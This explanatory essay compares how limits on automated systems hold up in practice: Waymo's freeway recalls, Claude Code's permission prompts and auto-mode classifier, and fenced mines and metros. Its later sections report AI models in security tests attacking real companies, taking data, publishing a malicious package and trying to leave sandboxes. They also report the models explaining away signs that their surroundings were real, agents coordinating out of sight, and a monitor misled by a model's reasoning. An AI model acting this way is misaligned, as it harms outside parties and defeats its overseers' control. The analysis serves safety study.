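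If the car fails to recognise the zone, better sensors, better maps or a separate domain monitor might solve the problem. If it recognises the zone but gives it too low a priority, none of these will help, since the software already has the information it needs. The San Antonio car that slowed for floodwater and then drove on made a similar mistake.

Waymo addressed both causes. Its new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them more appropriately against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. The company also changed its operations to keep cars away from planned roadworks. It began installing the software on 16 June, began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

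Passengers noticed the return to freeways later. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, dated it to the end of July, as did other news reports. Both dates could be right if Waymo first sent cars onto freeways without passengers or in very small numbers, but the company did not say this in the recall report.

### The second closure

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. It drove briefly on to the shoulder. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes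 footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo said none of the autumn incidents led to a collision or an injury.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, both for testing and for carrying passengers. A spokesperson told KQED that the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones made driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

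Eight days after the order, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One dealt with closed freeway lanes, and the other with cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer directed traffic by hand. According to Rivers, Waymo had fixed the second fault in software before it filed the recall, but it had no fix for the first, so the interim remedy was to keep its cars off freeways. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system, while the November recalls also covered the sixth.

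The eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, about two a week, were rare compared with the size of the service. Waymo was providing about half a million trips a week, or nearly 2.9 million in those 40 days, so there was about one incident for every 260,000 trips. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. But most trips don't use a freeway, and if one in ten did, the rate was about one in 26,000 freeway trips.

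The lack of collisions in eleven entries is weak evidence of safety. If one entry in 500 ended with a car hitting a worker, eleven entries would still pass without such a collision about 98% of the time. But at two entries a week, a fleet of that size would hit a worker about once every five years, and more often if it grew.

### School buses

Waymo's software can also create a new problem even when the domain stays the same. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's account of one case. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses and public buses. They must also remain stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing.

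A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could wrongly classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the path. The rule about priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour until the new prediction method gave it wrong inputs.

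Waymo spotted the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on before the bus's stop arm had retracted. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its usual release schedule. By the 17th, its cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour. No collisions occurred. Waymo recalled the 3,067 affected vehicles in December.

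As with the construction zones, the software had put a reasonable aim ahead of a more important one. School buses use most residential streets, so a tighter domain could hardly have prevented this without keeping the taxis off the roads on school mornings and afternoons.

### What widening did to novelty

The people who design driverless cars already knew about most of these hazards. J3016 mentions unannounced roadworks and police officers who override the normal traffic rules, and American driving tests cover school buses. The freeway entries were novel only in that the software had not been prepared for those particular arrangements of signs, cones and traffic.

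Whether the later freeway closures were new to Waymo depends on how engineers group events. If all freeway closures count as one kind of event, Waymo had seen that kind by 11 April and met nothing new afterwards. But a system that handles one closure may still fail at another, and if closures are grouped more narrowly to reflect this, some of the later entries into closed lanes were probably new kinds. Waymo changed its operations after Phoenix, and cars then got through a line of cones in the Bay Area. It changed its software in June, and cars entered closed lanes again in October. A company that used the broad grouping would have underestimated the share of events that were of unseen kinds and expected each fix to cover more than it did.

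The useful boundary was a limit on the type of road. A geofence around Phoenix or the Bay Area would not have kept the hazard out, because both have freeways and close lanes for repairs. The DMV imposed such a limit in November, and Waymo kept a similar one in the eight operating areas where it had never opened freeways.

In the formula for harm, allowing driverless cars onto freeways probably changed severity more than it changed the share of situations the cars had not seen. A car has about 2.6 times as much kinetic energy at 65 mph as at 40 mph, and the people in a construction zone are on foot. Even if freeways had fewer kinds of odd events than city streets, each event the car misjudged would be expected to cause more harm. This may help explain why engineers expected freeways to be easy and regulators treated failures there as urgent.

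### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a person at the wheel. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in the company's comparison with human drivers, the cars were in 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury, 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or a death, and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt.

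Waymo's analysts estimate the human crash rate from police reports and traffic volumes in the areas where the cars operate. They adjust it for crashes that people do not report to the police, because leaving these out would make human drivers look safer than they are. They also adjust it because the taxis spend more time than the average driver in busy districts. Without this adjustment, the estimated human rate would be too high for quiet roads and too low for downtown. Waymo made the comparison itself, but the reductions are so large that a moderate error in the human rate would not reverse them. If the true human rate were a third lower than Waymo's estimate, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 73%.

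This record is good evidence that the taxis, over the whole mix of roads they have driven, injure far fewer people than human drivers would. It is much weaker evidence about the conditions Waymo added last. Passenger service on freeways ran for only about six months before the May closure, and all the earlier miles were driven without it. Suppose that freeways made up 5% of the 270 million miles, and that human drivers have the same injury crash rate on freeways as on other roads. If the cars were 86% safer than people on city streets and no safer on freeways, the overall reduction would be 82%.

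Deaths are even harder to assess for one type of road. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an assessment would need 275 million miles without a death. Waymo has only now driven about that many miles in total, so any part of its record, such as its freeway miles, is far too short.

The record also leaves out near misses. The autumn entries happened after June, but they would not have worsened the injury figures anyway, because no one crashed. Waymo's engineers and the DMV had to look instead at the number of times a car went where it should not have been to see that something was wrong. Such events are also more frequent than crashes, so they are more useful for checking a new part of the domain.

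Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so it is hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions. In the school-bus fault, for example, a single release changed behaviour that had been sound. Reimer also thinks that robotaxis will need to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand, but this is a view about what the public will accept and can't be settled with the crash data.

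### Systems meant to drive anywhere

Tesla and Wayve, a British company, have tried to avoid city-by-city domains. Both train neural networks on driving from many places, hoping the networks will learn skills that work on any road. Neither relies on the detailed street maps that Waymo prepares for each area.

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which customers can use on most kinds of road. Like Tesla's weaker Autopilot, it is a level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. Wayve tested its software in dozens of cities in Europe, Asia and North America in 2025, with a trained operator on board. It plans to supply the software to carmakers and robotaxi services.

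A supervised fleet that drives everywhere has an advantage with the long tail of rare events, because it meets the odd junctions and unusual vehicles of many cities while a person is there to correct it. The company can then train on those events before it opens a driverless service in any of the cities. Waymo's approach produces a deeper record of each area, but its fleet starts to learn a new city's peculiarities only when it arrives there.

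It is hard to measure how well a supervised system would drive by itself. If the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99% of them, the car will crash about once in a million miles. Software that makes a mistake every 1,000 miles, with a driver who catches 99.9%, produces the same crash rate. A low crash rate under supervision therefore doesn't show how well the software drives, since systems of quite different ability can have the same rate. Records of how often drivers intervene are more informative, but drivers differ in how soon they step in, and some interventions are unnecessary.

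Tesla used a geofence when it opened a robotaxi service in part of Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. It enlarged the area within weeks. Tesla could offer supervised driving almost everywhere, but it restricted the cars for which it had to take more responsibility. A California State Assembly document covering testing up to November 2025 lists 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six with a permit to test without one. It names Waymo as the only company with a permit to deploy driverless vehicles.

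Waymo's expansion into 13 operating areas suggests that much of what a car learns in one city carries over to others, so a general system may still be possible. But the two approaches are more alike in practice than their advertising suggests. Both give the car wide freedom only while a person is watching, and start with a bounded area when they remove that person. For now, Waymo has the better evidence because it has by far the larger public record of driving without anyone at the wheel.

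### Tightening the limits again

A regulator can quickly take away a whole domain, as happened to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Cruise and Waymo both received permission for paid driverless service throughout San Francisco on 10 August 2023. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV told the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet.

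Cruise's cars normally pulled over after a collision, which made sense for a minor scrape. In this case the software wrongly concluded that the car had been hit from the side, so it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because of the danger and because it found that the company had misrepresented its cars' safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

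Waymo also tightened its limits quickly. It restricted freeway driving a day after the May incidents and narrowed its cars' operations on the day of the San Antonio flood accident. It could do this because it owns every car and controls the software centrally, so it had no customers to notify or persuade. When the service lost the use of freeways in November, passengers took longer trips on ordinary streets, and the company still carried half a million passengers a week.

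Waymo took much longer to decide on restrictions than to impose them. In April, it restricted freeway driving after six entries into closed lanes. The autumn incidents began at the start of October, but Waymo kept driving on freeways until the DMV acted on 11 November. It tried a smaller step first, a software update on 6 November, but three cars entered closed lanes after that. By then, a full retreat would have done Waymo more commercial harm than in the spring, because it had already paused the service once and spent the summer restoring it. A company has more commercial reason to keep a wider domain as the service that depends on it grows.

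After the May incidents, Waymo says it returned to freeways within about five weeks, once it had prepared a remedy. This time the DMV decides whether Waymo can return. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations inside their domain. The restriction stays if the DMV still finds deficiencies. Potter reports no timetable for the DMV's review.

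The published conditions include no target rate, and any strict target would take a long time to prove on the road. Suppose the autumn rate was one entry in 26,000 freeway trips and the DMV wanted 95% confidence that the new rate was at least ten times lower. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 780,000 freeway trips without an entry. At 50,000 freeway trips a week, that would take nearly four months, and Waymo cannot run that service in California while the restriction lasts. Test cars with specialists on board will cover the distance far more slowly.

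Because a closed lane is now a known hazard, Waymo can shorten the process by staging closures on a test track with different patterns of cones, signs and nearby traffic. The tests will cover only the patterns its engineers think of. For the others, Waymo would have to reopen gradually, perhaps on a few freeways at hours when no work is planned, and count every entry into a closed lane, whether or not anyone is hurt.

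## How restrictions on AI agents have held in use

Waymo could close freeways to its whole fleet at once, but many AI agents run on their users' own computers, where each user decides what the agent may do and can change that decision in seconds. Much of the public data on how people use this control comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Its coding agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's machine. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the user decided which of these actions it could take.

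### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, on about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from the user's message until the agent stops. Anthropic interprets the difference as a shift from checking each step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

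A user can interrupt an agent only after it has started. That is usually soon enough for a change to a file, which the user can reverse, but nobody can recall a payment or an email. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions a day would take two irreversible ones, and a user who only watches might notice them too late.

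The rise from 20% to 40% may overstate how far an ordinary user loosens the limits. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was a keen user who had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before. Anthropic also says that some of those who stayed were probably just changing a default setting that had never suited them.

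Time limits on agents also loosened. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They lengthened steadily, without jumping when Anthropic released a better model, which suggests that users were extending their trust not only because models improved. These longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

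People also supervised hard tasks less closely than easy ones. In the sample from other companies' agents, a person was involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and found that it tended to label actions as involving a person when they didn't, so the real figures are probably lower. Claude Code compensated a little by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though nobody measured whether it asked at the right moments.

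### Standing permissions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval. The high approval rate for prompts doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were doubtful. Still, people seem to think about a few large decisions and approve many small ones without much thought.

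In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that let certain commands run without a prompt. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% had rules with much the same effect, because they let the agent start an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. Such a rule permits far more than it seems to. If both percentages refer to all active users, as they appear to, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that removed the limit. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

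A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users had either started a session this way or told the agent not to ask again about commands.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* partly explains why users turn off permission prompts. A sandbox is safe, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, whereas turning off the prompts takes one setting. Users who do so can work without interruption and usually see no harm, so they have little reason to turn the prompts back on.

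### People and an automated check

Anthropic responded with auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action before it runs and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Auto mode also suspends the broadest standing permissions, such as those for interpreters, because they would let commands skip the classifier. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August.

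To justify the change, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being assessed but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the automated check.

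| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check caught 937 (89%). A person working alongside the check would have stopped only six more, raising the total to 89.6%. Fatigue affected the testers, who refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check did equally well throughout.

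Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result because it was testing its own product. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. But even if real developers caught three times as much as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half of what the check caught.

More seriously, Anthropic did not publish how many harmless commands the check blocked in this experiment, and a check that refused everything would have scored 100%. The payroll company Gusto, which uses auto mode, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions. That rate is tolerable for users, but it doesn't measure how many of the blocks were justified.

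Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a language model graded the sessions and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

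### A judgement in place of a boundary

The change also replaced a fixed boundary with what Hong and colleagues call a neural guardrail, a second model whose judgement offers no guarantee.

A check that uses judgement handles cases nobody listed in advance better than a fixed rule does. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the account, and the check detected that this went far beyond the request. A fixed rule could have banned that role only if someone had thought of it first, and it would also have blocked people who legitimately need the role.

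The check misses some actions it should catch, and its misses can be systematic. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with deliberately hostile actions, it missed 12% of them. After Anthropic improved the check in response, it still missed 7%. An outside study found a larger gap, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Researchers from universities in Hong Kong and Zurich ran the agent, with the older Sonnet 4.6 model, through 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous. Of the 253 actions it took, 93 were edits to files inside the project, which the check lets through without review. The agent often made such edits when the usual command was missing, so an edit could have the same effect as a command the check would have examined.

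Auto mode keeps some fixed limits. For example, the check should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, and users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That fits the figures on plans, since people are better at judging a few important decisions than hundreds of small ones. Nuro, a driverless-car company, had already built a similar prototype for its own engineers. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person, much as a robotaxi calls a remote assistant.

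How much such a check contributes depends on the model it guards. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to try 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in web pages or files to make an agent act against its user. With ten attempts at each, none succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But even without a check, only 0.09% of the attacks on average succeeded against the latest Claude models, so nearly all of the resistance came from the models themselves. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded without a check and 5.8% with OpenAI's own version of one. OpenAI has since updated that check, so the 5.8% figure may be out of date.

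### Four tests that reached real systems

Claude Code's users deliberately loosened the agent's limits. In four incidents in 2026, a limit failed because people had misconfigured it and nobody noticed.

All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. The model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic switches off the safeguards that normally block such work so that the tests can measure what the model can do. The test environment, built by an outside partner, was supposed to be isolated from the internet to make this safe, but a misconfiguration left it connected.

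Anthropic began looking for similar cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that those agents had coordinated for days on an unauthorised shared message board.

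Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it described on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it discovered a batch of runs that this search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of model activity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity. Anthropic reported this in a full assessment on 9 September.

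| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, tried eight times to give up, then broke into an unrelated party's system | It used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and took user data | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
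| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 outside machines installed it | The repository removed the package within an hour |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target had shut down | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

Anthropic notified the affected parties. It believes the 15 machines belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to inspect them, but Mythos 5 used credentials from one machine to reach the owner's database.

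The first search found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic did not publish how many of those runs had a working internet connection. If only a few hundred did, the models misbehaved in a sizeable share of them. When a barrier limits what models can do, a low incident rate is mostly evidence of how well the barrier works, rather than of how the models would behave without it.

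### The missing boundary

The prompts falsely stated that the models had no internet access, and they did not specify which systems were in scope. Unlike the invoice agent, which had a table of permitted tools, suppliers and amounts, these agents had no written domain. The false statement about internet access gave them a reason to treat real systems as part of the game.

Anthropic now wants limits phrased as instructions rather than descriptions. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the example of replacing "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet". If someone has left a connection open, the description becomes false when the model most needs a limit, but the instruction still applies.

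Two of the agents also lacked a working fallback. The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command for doing so was broken. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and no one had told the model what to do in that case. Anthropic later reran this model from various points in its record, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The instruction worked more reliably when added early. The model gave up within four turns every time when restarted from the moment it discovered the dead target, but within ten turns only 40% of the time when restarted from a later point, where it was considering whether the internet it had access to was real.

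### Why the models kept going

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because the models had described the real internet as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, saying it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from their own statements. It also named two faults in their behaviour, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and they were willing to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

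Anthropic found evidence of biased reasoning by comparing how Mythos 5 judged the same evidence during the incident and outside it. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence on its own to fresh copies of the model, they classed 79% of it as coming from real systems. The model could recognise signs that the systems were real, but mostly explained them away once it was committed to a plan.

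The evidence for recklessness comes from replays in which Anthropic changed what Mythos 5 saw. At one decision point, stronger signs that the systems were real raised the share of replays in which the model said they were real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. It stopped using that route only when told unmistakably that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

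Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. In replays, it went on to use the company's system about 69% of the time, and evidence that the business was genuine barely changed that rate. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and most of that use was harmless reading. An explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. A plain statement of scope would probably have prevented the incident involving Opus 4.7.

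The research model tested at length whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong conclusion, and stopped much later when it came across a real company's name. In July, Anthropic had taken this as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may have been luck.

A reminder about scope worked on Mythos 5, but only briefly. The table shows how often the model stopped in replays, by the number of turns between the reminder and the harmful step.

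| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

This measures how an advisory restriction weakens over a long task, and the effect dropped quickly. The figures probably understate the value of a rule that is in the prompt from the start, because by this stage the model had already committed to a course of action and had its own earlier steps in its context. Even so, a test run in these incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and a rule that needs repeating every turn should be enforced in software.

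### Testing the models again

Four incidents are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version. It gave the models a task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which each model did something severely harmful, such as attacking an outside system or deceiving a person. A second test used ordinary programming work unrelated to security, and counted attempts to escape the sandbox.

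| Model | Severely harmful action in the security test | Attempt to leave the sandbox in programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newest models in the comparison, did much better than Mythos 5 in both tests, but in the security test they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The improvement is clearer in the programming test, which also shows that the behaviour isn't confined to models told to attack something.

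Anthropic urges caution about the rates because another AI ran the simulated environment and tried to provoke bad behaviour, so real rates in similar conditions are probably lower. The company doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. Before every severely harmful action, the model said that its surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake. Because this was true in the simulation, it is hard to know what the same model would do when the statement is false, as it was in the incidents.

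The newer models' awareness of being tested complicates the comparison further. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing how often its models seem to recognise a test but little about how this changes their behaviour. In audits, Anthropic's reviewers found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and acted on that in 32% of records for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual because it is being observed, or worse because it concludes that nothing is real. The incidents suggest that the second possibility deserves as much attention as the first.

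### Isolation and good behaviour

Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also maintains that Claude should behave appropriately when other layers of protection fail. These views are compatible, but they lead to work on better sandboxes and better training respectively.

There is a strong, though limited, case for isolation, because these models had an open path and did not need to break out. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which nobody had verified. It now asks partners who test unreleased models without safeguards to check the isolation before every evaluation, confirm that each task can be solved, state the scope in the prompt and monitor runs as they happen. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts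 to find four models* goes further and treats the affair as a fault in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four tests.

A fault in the supply chain explains how the models got out but not what they did afterwards. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, nothing was misconfigured. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access, with their cybersecurity safeguards off, and had not told them to stay offline. The institute ran one challenge 122 times across several models. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these 19 actions.

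Mythos 5 did this in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK AISI no longer provides internet access as standard in such tests. Both Anthropic and the AISI found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested.

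Correctly configured isolation can also fail, as it did in OpenAI's case, where the models exploited a previously unknown flaw. Another layer then has to catch the behaviour, and Anthropic tested which of its own layers would have done so. Its new live monitors, built to detect escapes, caught it reliably. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which outperformed the human testers, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suspects that the research model's attack looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow.

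One of the monitors that review records afterwards did even worse. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it used the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation, and treated that description as true. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A second layer adds little if it relies on the first layer's account of what is happening. A program that compares a payment with a limit avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

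Developers can also train a model to accept limits, but Anthropic released Mythos 5 without some of this training. It had some early exercises that set the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting that the task was impossible. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on the alignment tests, though within the usual variation, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic now calls this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version that received more such training scored an average of 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic had the same incentive as users who switch off permission prompts, since a model that stops less often is more pleasant to work with.

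Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which trained the models and chose the tests. In September the company signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to the records and to employees. In October METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but this short review of an earlier Anthropic document relied on that document alone and was not part of the investigation. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents, so outsiders cannot yet check Anthropic's conclusion that its newer models are less likely to repeat them.

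## Whether restriction can stand in for alignment

The cybersecurity tests of 2026 relied on a barrier that nobody had verified, and the models got through a gap in it. The best evidence that restriction can replace alignment comes from other industries, which have kept automated machines behind barriers for decades without needing the machines to have judgement.

### Closed environments

A driverless metro train runs on track that no other traffic crosses. On many lines, platform-edge doors open only when a train has stopped behind them, so passengers can't fall in front of one. The control system has to keep trains apart and stop them in the right place, but it doesn't have to predict what a cyclist will do. UITP (2019), the international association of public transport operators, counted 64 fully automated metro lines in 42 cities at the end of 2018, covering 1,026 km. Nearly a quarter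 of the world's metro systems had at least one such line.

A welding robot in a car factory typically works behind a fence, and opening the gate cuts the power to its arm. The robot doesn't need to recognise people, because nobody can be within its reach while it moves.

Mines apply the same idea to larger and rougher sites. In New South Wales, NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline* uses the term "autonomous operating zone" for the area where machines may work without an operator. In Western Australia, Rio Tinto runs more than 360 driverless trucks, about 84% of its fleet in the Pilbara region, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. The trucks follow set courses inside a gated zone. Any staffed vehicle that enters must carry high-accuracy GPS, and a controller confirms by radio that it is visible to the system. The trucks slow down or stop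 to keep clear of it. One controller in Perth, some 1,500 km away, oversees about 25 trucks. Rio Tinto's manager for the region estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15%, partly because the trucks can go faster with fewer staffed machines around them.

Restricting driverless trucks to a gated mine does not keep them off wet roads. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, also in Western Australia, an unloaded driverless truck lost its grip as a storm passed and slid into the path of a loaded one, as AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident* reports. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025) records an empty driverless truck that veered off course on a wet road and stopped in the opposite lane. Mines also wet their own roads, using water carts to keep the dust down. Gating the site does little to prevent skids, but it limits what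 a sliding truck can hit, which will most likely be another truck or nothing at all, whereas on a public road it might be a family car.

The fence gives less protection to people who work inside it. The BBC describes a driverless train that ran into the back of a broken-down one. Workers had been repairing the front but got out before the collision. Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies such incidents at the University of Queensland, warns that workers can become so confident the machines will stop that they start taking risks.

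### Floridi and Robbins on enveloping

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this practice "enveloping", after the robotics term "envelope" for the space a robot can reach. Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, argues that people have been "enveloping the world" for decades, rebuilding parts of it to suit machines of limited ability. A dishwasher doesn't have to pick up a plate and look for dirt, because the plate sits in a closed box with jets of hot water. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a later Floridi book describes this as separating agency from intelligence, since the machine does the job without the understanding a person would bring to it. Floridi also writes in the Financial Times that carmakers build artificial environments around their robots instead of sending them out into the world.

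Floridi also warned that people might have to adapt to surroundings designed for machines. A city could give driverless cars a nearly perfect envelope by banning pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, but few people would want to live there.

Floridi attributed the progress of driverless vehicles to their surroundings becoming more suitable for them. This explanation fits metros and mines better than the newest systems. Detailed maps help robotaxis, but the streets have changed little, and the cars have learned to deal with cyclists who were always there. AI agents use the same email and websites as everyone else, and most of these have not been rebuilt for them.

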